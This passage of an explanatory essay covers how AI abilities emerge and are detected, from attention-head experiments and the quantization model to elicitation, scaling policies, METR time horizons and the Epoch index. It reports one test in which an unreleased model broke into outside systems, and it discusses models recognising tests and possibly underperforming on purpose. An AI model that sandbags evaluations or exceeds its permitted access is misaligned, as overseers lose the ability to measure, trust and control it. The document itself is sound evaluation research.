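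The researchers then looked for what had changed inside the network. They gave the same prompt to the first checkpoint that could do a task and to the one before it. They copied one head's attention pattern from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, changed nothing else, and measured how much the probability of the correct token rose. After testing every head this way, they copied in the patterns of the 16 most helpful heads together. The earlier checkpoint then achieved most of the later one's performance, so it already had most of what the task required and mainly lacked the right attention patterns. In the sentence about two people, for instance, a head that had given much of its weight to the wrong name, John, now gave most of it to Mary.

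This is stronger evidence than a coincidence in timing because the researchers changed the patterns and the skill changed with them. They also tracked the probability of the correct token, which can change gradually, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jumps.

A skill could develop steadily between checkpoints and still look sudden, because most checkpoints are 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, apart. Each curve also covers only one prompt. Different prompts for the same task became solvable at different points in training, so a score averaged over many prompts would rise more gradually. The team also chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt it then used to show the recovery, which makes the result look stronger. But the choice wasn't arbitrary, since for the copying task in the largest models, two prompts shared on average about 6 of their 16 most helpful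 heads, nearly five times the overlap expected by chance.

### A puzzle with a known solution

In ordinary text, nobody knows exactly which earlier tokens an attention head should use. Baherwani and colleagues therefore built an artificial task, the linear map, in which the correct tokens are known. The model receives 16 random bits and must produce 16 more. Each output bit depends on three input bits, and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. The three positions differ from one output bit to the next but stay fixed throughout training. For example, if an output bit depends on positions 2, 7 and 11, and these hold 1, 0 and 1, that output bit is 0.

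A model that has found two of the three positions still can't do better than guessing, because the third bit reverses the answer half the time. Partial progress therefore doesn't improve accuracy, which makes a sudden gain likely.

The researchers trained a one-layer transformer with eight heads on this task. Its loss stayed flat for long stretches and then fell in sharp steps, and at each step the model learned the rule for one output bit. In the step they examined most closely, two heads shifted together from attending almost uniformly to attending to the correct positions. Networks with different seeds learned the bits in different orders and at different times.

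The team then added extra weight to the correct positions in every head, and the plateaus disappeared. With eight relevant input bits instead of three, an ordinary network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while one with the added weight finished learning in under 1,000. The hard part was finding the relevant bits rather than working out the answer from them.

The number of possible choices partly explains the difficulty. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose 8 out of 16, and about 600 million ways to choose 16 out of 32. The networks did worst when each output depended on a middling number of bits, and with 32 input bits they almost always failed unless each output depended on just one bit or on all of them. This was true even for 2 bits out of 32, which can be chosen in only 496 ways, fewer than the 560 that the networks could handle with 16 input bits.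 A longer input therefore seems to make the search harder in some other way too.

### Why averages and single runs mislead

Zhao and colleagues trained up to 250 small networks of each size. A normal graph combines the chance that a run succeeds with how well the successful runs do, but with this many runs the researchers could measure the two separately.

Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed ones score 0%, and that the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. The average scores are 9%, 27%, 54% and 81%, which looks like steady improvement even though each model scores either 0% or 90%. A developer who trains one model per size has a 71% chance of seeing a single clean jump from 0% to 90%, and where it falls depends on luck. The most likely place is between the second and third sizes, but the chance of a clean jump there is only 34%. About a quarter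 of developers would see a larger model fail where a smaller one had succeeded.

Zhao and colleagues found much the same pattern in networks learning to add long numbers. They trained the networks on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. As the networks grew, the most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average score mostly rose gradually. There was also a real threshold, but at a smaller size than the jump. No network with fewer than three layers learned to add the longer numbers. Some with three layers did, and networks with more layers were more likely to.

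The average score across runs can even fall while the successful runs improve. In a counting task, making the networks wider at first lowered the average because fewer runs succeeded.

A third experiment concerned English grammar. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, a speaker moves "does" to the front, but a crude rule that moves the first auxiliary verb would pick "doesn't". The researchers' training questions fitted both rules. With a training mixture that favoured the correct rule, three-layer networks scored around 70% on test sentences where the two rules gave different answers. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but a few scored 0% because they consistently applied the crude rule.

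The 80 partly retrained copies of Qwen2.5 fell into separate groups on MMLU, but their training losses formed a single smooth cluster, so training loss would not have revealed the split. With a model three times as large, every run learned to give valid answers. Scale therefore seems to reduce the role of luck, but whether the largest models learn a skill at the limit of their ability may still depend on luck.

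### How sudden gains can add up to a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer an explanation of how skills could arrive suddenly while the overall loss falls smoothly. They suppose that predicting text requires a huge number of separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model either has a given quantum or doesn't, and it learns the most often used ones first. They also assume that the usefulness of the quanta follows a power law, so that the share of tokens that benefit from the kth quantum is

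p_k = c / k^(α+1)

where c and α are constants. Suppose a token has loss b before the model learns the relevant quantum and a lower loss, a, afterwards. A model that has learned the first n quanta still has the higher loss on all the tokens that need later ones:

L = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The sum in brackets shrinks in proportion to 1/n^α. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, then n is proportional to the size of the model, and the loss above its floor follows a power law in model size, as in Kaplan and colleagues' formula. Michaud's team measured an exponent of 0.083 on six Pythia models, close to Kaplan's 0.076. They left out a seventh model, which did not fit the trend.

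With α = 0.083, a model that had learned a million quanta would still have about 30% of its original reducible loss. Learning the next quantum would remove about one part in 40 million of that original loss, far too little to notice on a loss curve.

Michaud and colleagues showed that the mechanism can work using an artificial dataset of 500 types of puzzle. Solving each type meant determining whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 was odd or even, and the frequencies of the types followed a power law. As the researchers increased the amount of data or the size of the network, the average loss fell smoothly, but the loss on each type dropped suddenly, roughly in order from most to least frequent. However, they had designed the data to meet their assumptions, and networks tend to learn puzzles of this kind all at once.

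The evidence from real text was weaker. Across Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens fell sharply at one size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud's team suggests that most tokens draw on many quanta. They acknowledge that gradual learning may be a simpler assumption, and that some sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one run per size. They also tried to find the quanta by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how each would change the smallest model's parameters. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. Group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with a predicted −1.08, and the uncertainty was at least 0.2.

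Baherwani and colleagues later saw Pythia models abruptly learn to continue numbered lists, among other tasks, so the behavior of at least one proposed quantum fits the theory.

Other researchers have since used and criticized the theory. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a scaling law for training on limited text, on the reasoning that repeated text supplies no new rare skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps. Some rival explanations don't need separate skills. Yizhou Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* attributes part of the loss to interference, which occurs because a network has to represent many more features than its width allows. It attributes another part to errors that extra layers average out.

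The original theory treats quanta as independent, but some skills build on others. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 91 simple tasks through the training of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models learned the tasks in a similar order, even across model families, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. Copying came first, and multistep arithmetic and harder reasoning came late. In 54 of 76 cases, a task made by combining two others, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals, appeared no earlier than its parts.

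Skills can be learned in a stable order even if their timing is random, because a skill can arrive early in one run and late in another and still come before a much harder skill in both. But the agreement between models on the order was much weaker when the researchers set the accuracy threshold relative to each model's own best score instead of using the same threshold for every model.

### What a network's shape changes

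Kaplan and colleagues found that a network's shape barely affected its loss as long as its total size stayed the same, but experiments by Baherwani and colleagues suggest that shape can matter a great deal for a particular skill. On both artificial tasks in these experiments, networks with more attention heads did better. The researchers suspect that each head learns independently, so a network with more heads has more chances to learn a useful pattern.

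Their second task used rows of coloured cells, in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The rule changed from example to example, so the network also had to work it out from the earlier rows. With the total width fixed at 128, using 128 tiny heads let the network learn the linear map quickly but slowed learning on the coloured cells, probably because each head had too little room for information about the rule. Extra layers helped with the coloured cells but hurt on the linear map, where networks with 8 or 12 layers failed completely.

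Networks also took much longer to start learning the cell task when the rows were longer, even though the task needs the same simple attention pattern at every length. With 512 cells per row, no network made progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers pushed the heads towards the right cells, the wait fell to about 100 steps at every length. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found a similar effect in a simplified transformer. The time until an induction head formed grew with the square of the context length, so doubling the context would roughly quadruple the wait.

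Baherwani's team also tried architectures without ordinary attention. MLP-Mixer, which combines information from different positions using learned weights that are the same for every input, learned the linear map about ten times faster than a transformer. It did worse than the transformer on the coloured cells, because it had to learn the same neighbour pattern separately for every position. Several other architectures, including Mamba and RWKV, did worse than a transformer on both tasks.

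These results are compatible with Kaplan's finding, which concerned average loss on ordinary text. Baherwani's tasks each depend on a single skill, so they exaggerate any effect of shape. But a detail of the architecture can determine when, or even whether, a model learns a particular skill, even if researchers can safely ignore that detail when forecasting average loss.

### From repeated strings to programs

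Most of this evidence comes from small networks and very simple tasks. GPT-3 is more than 400 times the size of the largest Pythia model that Baherwani and colleagues tested, and they say it is an open question whether their results extend to larger models and more sophisticated skills. Their language tasks require one correct token, while a working Python function usually requires dozens.

Some parts of programming resemble these tasks. To finish the line `return total`, a model may have to pick out a variable name from hundreds of tokens earlier and ignore everything in between. Models plausibly learn such attention patterns suddenly, and later in training when the relevant tokens are far away. Programming also requires knowing syntax and libraries and understanding what the user wants, which models may learn in other ways. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*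 (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes research in which models learn new facts in two stages, first forming a rough circuit quickly and then refining it more slowly.

If coding combines many skills, the quantization model predicts gradual improvement, unless those skills are learned at about the same point. This fits the fairly steady rise that Austin and colleagues found when they allowed 80 attempts per problem. The model also suggests that GPT-3's ability to write Python did not depend on one lucky seed, although luck could have affected narrower skills, such as using a particular library.

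The order of learning is probably the easiest result to extend, since Liu and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion parameters. Two of their 7-billion-parameter models, one trained mostly on natural language and the other with a strong emphasis on code, learned the 91 tasks in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.87. None of those tasks involved writing a program. The same method would work for coding if researchers tested a model's saved checkpoints on graded programming problems, but they would need several training runs with different random seeds to tell how much of the timing was due to chance.

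## How researchers look for abilities nobody tested for

A benchmark can reveal only the abilities its designers thought to test. The GPT-3 paper, for instance, had no programming test. Testing saved checkpoints has the same limitation, because researchers must choose a skill before they can see when it appears. To find other abilities, they have to try tasks outside the benchmark or look more closely at tasks the model seems to fail.

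### Getting a model to do its best

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can by changing the prompt, giving it tools or fine-tuning it. A researcher starts with a task on which the model scored poorly, and ends with a better score or some reason to think the model can't do better.

Step-by-step prompting, also called chain-of-thought prompting, is the best-known example. Suppose a shop has 23 boxes of 12 pens and sells 57 pens. A model that must say immediately how many are left has to produce 219 with no working. If it first writes that 23 × 12 = 276, that number becomes part of the text it is continuing, and it only has to subtract 57. In 2022 researchers got models to do this by putting worked examples in the prompt. Others soon found that adding "Let's think step by step" often helped even without examples. Both methods worked on versions of GPT-3, a model people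 had been using since 2020.

Other changes to the set-up can matter as much. Solved examples in the prompt helped Google's model write correct programs, and extra fine-tuning helped Codex do so too. A model that fails completely without tools can succeed with them, as Claude did when it used a compiler and test suite to translate Bun.

A model may also score badly on a dangerous task because its makers trained it to refuse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, therefore required testers to use versions without that safety training. At a minimum, testers had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often.

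Elicitation still needs a task to start from, and researchers never know whether a better prompt exists. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that framework, notes that OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

### Giving experts an open-ended problem

Experts can explore a model without an answer key. They use the model to work on a realistic problem, and other experts judge the results.

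The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of such an exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Participants each worked on one of two scientific scenarios for up to 16 hours. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5.

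The participants' statements are weak evidence, since people are poor judges of what they could have done otherwise, but the graders' estimates agree with them. The exercise also exposed faults that a benchmark could easily miss. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. No report had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Experts are expensive, and they mostly explore their own fields. Their results also depend on the software around the model. The teams in this exercise reported significant practical problems, and some may have come from the product rather than the model.

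### Letting one model invent tasks for another

A model can propose tasks much faster than people can. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, give one model the role of scientist and another the role of subject. The same model can play both. The search repeats these steps:

1. The scientist sees a random sample from an archive of earlier tasks, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting.
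2. It writes a new family of tasks as Python code, with instructions, particular cases and a way to score the answers. It then checks the code for errors and adjusts the difficulty.
3. It compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it if it adds nothing interesting.
4. The subject attempts the tasks several times. The program records consistent success as an ability and consistent failure as a weakness, and adds the tasks to the archive.

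Lu and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds in which OpenAI's GPT-4o both proposed the tasks and attempted them. This produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, including code generation, legal interpretation and puzzles, at about 10 cents per task. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that the researchers could not find online. But when it had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalize each one and replace "dog" with "cat", it failed to make the replacement. About a fifth of its proposals still counted as new at the end, so the search had not exhausted the possible tasks.

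The main weakness is the scoring. Code checks the answer when a task has only one correct answer, and GPT-4o judges the rest. In a survey, people considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid, and the automatic scores mostly agreed with theirs, with an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the automatic scoring was slightly too generous, and it agreed less with people on very difficult tasks, where an unexpected new ability is most likely to show up.

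One of the successes that Lu and colleagues highlight looks like a scoring mistake. GPT-4o was given three views of a solid object and had to describe the object. The front view seems to be a square 4 units high with a triangle 3 units high on top, for a total of 7, but the side view is only 5 units tall. GPT-4o didn't point out the contradiction and described a pyramid with a height of 3 and a total height of 5.

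The method also finds only abilities that the scientist model can propose tasks for and score. It used step-by-step prompting to test the subject model, so it could miss skills that depend on tools or fine-tuning. Still, a search of this kind would probably have found GPT-3's ability to write web pages, but no model in 2020 was good enough to run one.

Once the archive exists, researchers can use it like any other fixed benchmark. Lu and colleagues reused all 1,330 tasks, unchanged, to compare GPT-4o with a weaker model, Llama 3 8B.

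### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group first and to more people later. These users try things that nobody at the company considered. For example, an early tester showed OpenAI that GPT-3 could build web pages. If the model turns out to have a dangerous skill, fewer people have access to it than if it had been released to everyone at once.

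Anthropic now releases its strongest models at two levels of access. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Organizations working in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

This arrangement limits harm, but it also reduces what the company can learn from public use. Fable's safeguards are meant to block the requests most likely to reveal a dangerous skill, so millions of ordinary conversations may provide little evidence of one, and the company has to rely on the smaller group with access to Mythos to find it.

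Developers can also study records of real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers automated monitoring of the company's internal use of its models. The monitoring is meant to catch misbehaviour, but the same records could reveal a skill that nobody had tested, as long as someone had used it.

### Testing on a schedule and leaving a margin

For a few dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, developers set a threshold in advance and test new models against it rather than waiting for users to discover the ability.

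Under the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested thoroughly. Either of two conditions was enough:

- The model's effective compute had grown at least fourfold. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing. If a new design does as well on the relevant tasks as the old design would with four times the training compute, the increase is fourfold, even if the developer only doubled the actual compute.
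- Six months of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and other elicitation had accumulated. The company used calendar time because it had no good way to measure these gains.

If the model met either condition, the company had to identify the most likely routes to serious harm, test for the skills those routes required, try hard to elicit those skills, and informally forecast how the results would change before the next round of testing. If the company could not show that the model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

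Developers want a warning while a model is still some way below the threshold for a dangerous ability, because the model can become more dangerous between tests. If a developer plans to test again at four times the effective compute and the ability appears at three times, the developer will have trained a dangerous model without knowing it. Better prompts could also bring out the ability in the model already tested, and someone could steal that model and fine-tune it.

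Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set this margin at a factor of six. That would cover a fourfold gap between tests and a further 1.5-fold gain from better elicitation. The company dropped the number in October 2024 because, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support confident predictions about the right margin.

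A safety margin measured in compute also works only if weaker models show early signs of a dangerous skill. If the skill goes from absent to dangerous within a single fourfold increase in compute, a test on the earlier model will not detect it, however sensitive the test is.

Version 3.4, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December, has no fixed compute trigger. The company must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of concluding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. This schedule is easier to keep as methods change, but it relies more on the company's judgement of what counts as "significantly".

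OpenAI combines a growing set of automated tests, which it can run often, with slower "deep dives" by experts. Its *Preparedness Framework* cites more frequent releases as a reason for needing tests that scale. OpenAI can now improve a model without a major new training run, so a testing schedule based only on training compute would miss some changes.

The tests can be risky too. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model got into outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test. In August the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards successful behaviour, while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework.

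### The cybersecurity skill of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of its Mythos models. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that the model could find previously unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and could write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack a system.

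The researchers, who work at Anthropic, say the company did not explicitly train the model for this. They attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, and point out that the same improvements make the model better at repairing flaws. The skill was less accidental than GPT-3's ability to write Python, because a model that is very good at understanding and repairing software already has many of the skills needed to attack it.

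Anthropic found the skill through its own tests. It regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst failure they can cause on a scale from 1 to 5. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached levels 1 and 2 a combined total of about 250 to 275 times and level 3 once. Mythos Preview reached levels 1 and 2 a combined total of 595 times and level 5 ten times.

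The count roughly doubled on the easier levels and went from zero to ten at the top level. One would expect this if the most serious failures require many steps to go right, as with the all-or-nothing scores on long answers. In another test, using Firefox flaws that Mozilla has since fixed, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

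Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on most of the company's existing security benchmarks, so those tests could no longer measure how good it was. Carlini and colleagues therefore had it search real software for flaws that nobody had reported. This also avoided the problem of memorization, because a model can't have learned an undiscovered flaw from its training data. Outside experts reviewed 198 of its reports and gave the flaw the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them.

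A month before the announcement, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That described an existing model, and Carlini and colleagues cite no forecast of how its successor would do. But the company had foreseen the general kind of ability, since its March 2025 policy listed advanced cyberattacks, including the discovery of unknown flaws, as an ability that needed continuing assessment. The policy set no threshold for it.

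Outside groups also found a large gain, which matters because Anthropic had reason to draw attention to its model's power. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tracked this skill since 2023, called Mythos Preview a step up from earlier models when performance was already improving quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in writing exploits.

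Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, call the skill a "step-change" and say it was one of the main reasons Anthropic gave the model first to a limited group, so that defenders could start fixing important software. Anthropic had been measuring the skill for several generations of models, so it was able to detect the gain before release, unlike the tests of GPT-3, which had not detected that model's ability to write JavaScript.

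### Why a failed test proves little

Even many failures can't show that a model will never do a task, though one success shows that it can. A model with a true success rate of 3% would still fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time, so 100 straight failures rule out only rates much above 3%. A rate of 0.1% would go unnoticed in about 90% of such tests. At that rate, an attacker who could make 1,000 attempts and check the results automatically would have about a 63% chance of at least one success.

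Searches on that scale are affordable. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on one operating system for less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. The calculation applies to only one combination of prompt and tools, and a better prompt or tool might raise the success rate from 0.1% to 50%.

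Testers also run out of hard tasks. In June 2026 METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not use the tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged it "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

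Finally, a model may recognize a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's checks of how Mythos 5.2 behaves in invented situations. In 43% of the transcripts, an automated reviewer with access to the model's internal workings concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. These checks measured behaviour, not ability, so they don't show that either model hid any skills. But a model that could tell when it was being tested could in principle do badly on purpose, and repeating the test would then not reveal its ability.

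Mowshowitz doubts that the tests would give advance warning of a sudden change. He agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 has not reached the company's higher threshold for biology, which concerns new kinds of weapon, but he objects to how the company decides this. Each model scores somewhat better than the last, and staff judge whether it has reached the threshold without saying what score would have been high enough. He expects that somebody will eventually find a way round the models' remaining weaknesses, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

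Developers had conceded part of this before he wrote. Anthropic says in its changelog that tests fixed in advance may miss emerging risks, and partly for this reason it switched to requiring a broader argument that a model is safe. In its August risk report, it lists the possibility that abilities "might change suddenly with scale" as one limitation of its analysis of misbehaving models. In its *System Card* (2026) for the Mythos 5.1 generation, Anthropic judged the model to be below the higher biology threshold "with some uncertainty" and kept the same biological safeguards on the public version as before.

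These precautions are sensible but mostly limit the damage from a missed change and do little to detect one. The Mythos case offers some support to both sides. Anthropic's tests caught a large jump before release, but only after the model had been built, and in a field where a computer can check whether an attack works. A comparable check in biology could take months of laboratory work, so Mowshowitz's doubt is harder to dismiss there.

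People can also disagree about whether a model has already crossed a threshold. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had access to extensive private data. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already passed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

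## How progress across model generations is checked for jumps

A new model almost always scores higher than the one before it, so a higher score alone does not show a jump. Researchers first estimate how much improvement to expect. They plot earlier models' scores against release dates, fit a line, and extend it to the new model's release date, with a margin for the usual scatter. A score within the margin is ordinary progress, and one well above it may be a jump.

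In 2026, Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.7 for a jump in ability using an internal index that combines many tests. A trend line through eight of its earlier models rose by about 13.6 points a year, and Opus 4.7 scored about one point above the line. This put it roughly a month ahead of the trend, which is within the error bars, so the test did not show a jump.

One high score can be luck. If several models in a row score above the trend line for earlier models, researchers can fit a second line to them and compare the slopes. After a one-off jump, later models stay above the old line by a fixed amount, but if progress has sped up, the gap keeps growing.

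Both checks need a measure that works for weak and strong models, but few benchmarks work for both. Early models all score near zero on a hard benchmark. An easy benchmark soon becomes saturated: the best models get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer show which is better.

### Time horizons

METR avoids part of this problem by grading tasks by how long they take people, so that it can put tasks of a few seconds and tasks of many hours on the same scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do self-contained tasks that a program can score. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length, or uses an estimate if it has no reliable times. Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits this curve to the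 results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the task's length, and METR fits h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. With a larger β, the chance of success falls faster as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

METR (2026) estimated in March that h was 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, and its other figures for the model imply a β of about 0.6. With these values, the model should succeed in about 80% of its attempts at 70-minute tasks, 75% at two-hour tasks and 40% at 24-hour tasks.

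A model with a 12-hour horizon is predicted to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people 12 hours, though models usually finish much faster than people do. That rate is an average, and the chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

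### How precise is 12 hours?

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. METR calculates such intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples from its tasks and the model's attempts, then refitting the curve to each sample. The width of the interval therefore mostly reflects how much the estimate depends on which tasks are in the set.

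An interval that wide makes it hard to spot a jump. Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. METR estimates that horizons have doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023. At that rate, Opus 4.6 should have reached about seven and a half hours. The estimate of twelve hours for Opus 4.6 is well above that, but seven and a half is comfortably inside the interval. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest, because both models attempt the same tasks. Even so, this result alone can't show that Opus 4.6 broke the trend.

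The upper end is so high because METR had few tasks that were hard enough. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a revision in January that enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that would take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31, and none of the tasks was longer than 30 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

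A handful of tasks can change a model's measured time horizon considerably. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from four long machine-learning problems, on which Opus 4.5 had succeeded in at most half its attempts and Opus 4.6 in at least 86%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are genuine, because Opus 4.6 is particularly good at problems of this kind. An earlier critique, *How to game the METR plot*, had warned that getting a few of the longest tasks right, through luck or overfitting, could raise a model's horizon considerably.

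The fitted curve can also give a model a shorter 50% horizon when its results improve. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and the 80% horizon almost doubled.

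### Why the trend is more reliable than the points

If every task took people half as long as METR estimated, every model's horizon would halve, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Individual horizons changed much more, rising by 28 to 47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts.

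Errors that affect only the long tasks are more serious, because only recent models can do those tasks. *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a 2026 note for METR by one of the original paper's main authors, acknowledges that if METR has misjudged the length of long tasks, it could also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. METR's January revision lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. This shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, so the same models appeared to have progressed about a quarter faster. The new figure was still within the old one's confidence interval.

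Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty for a model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily at most other lengths. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

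Measuring models by their time horizon, the length of the tasks they can complete, could make steady progress look like a jump, because in part of the range longer tasks are barely harder. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, had one of about an hour. Much of that tenfold rise fell in this part of the range, so some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may come from the scale.

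### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI uses a measure that doesn't depend on human times. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

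The method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose model A scores 50% on one benchmark and model B scores 50% on another. If a third model scored much lower on the second benchmark than on the first, the second is harder, so B is more capable than A. Ho and colleagues estimated the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On their scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

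Ho and colleagues then looked for a bend in the trend. The best fit had one in April 2024, with the most capable models improving by 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after, or 1.95 times as fast. To test the method, they also ran it on artificial data. When the data included a doubling of speed and moderate noise, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. But when the data included no change in speed, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Because the method picks the date that gives the best fit, it can easily fit a bend to random scatter. They therefore recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study.

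Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the scores of models released up to a certain date, predicted the scores of later models, then moved the date forward and repeated this. They judged each curve mainly by its errors in the six months after each date. A curve that merely follows the noise in old data does badly on this test.

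The researchers tested four measures. On three of them, the Epoch index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score, curves that allowed for acceleration predicted later models' results better than a single straight line. The most accurate used separate lines for ordinary models and reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the researchers could not determine a precise rate.

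The last measure, a programming test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration.

This is better evidence of a real acceleration than METR's graph alone, because the Epoch index and the mathematics score don't depend on human task times. But the evidence comes mostly from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and developers can train models on the results. Like training loss, a combined index can also hide a new skill if hardly any benchmarks test for it.

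### METR's assessment of Anthropic

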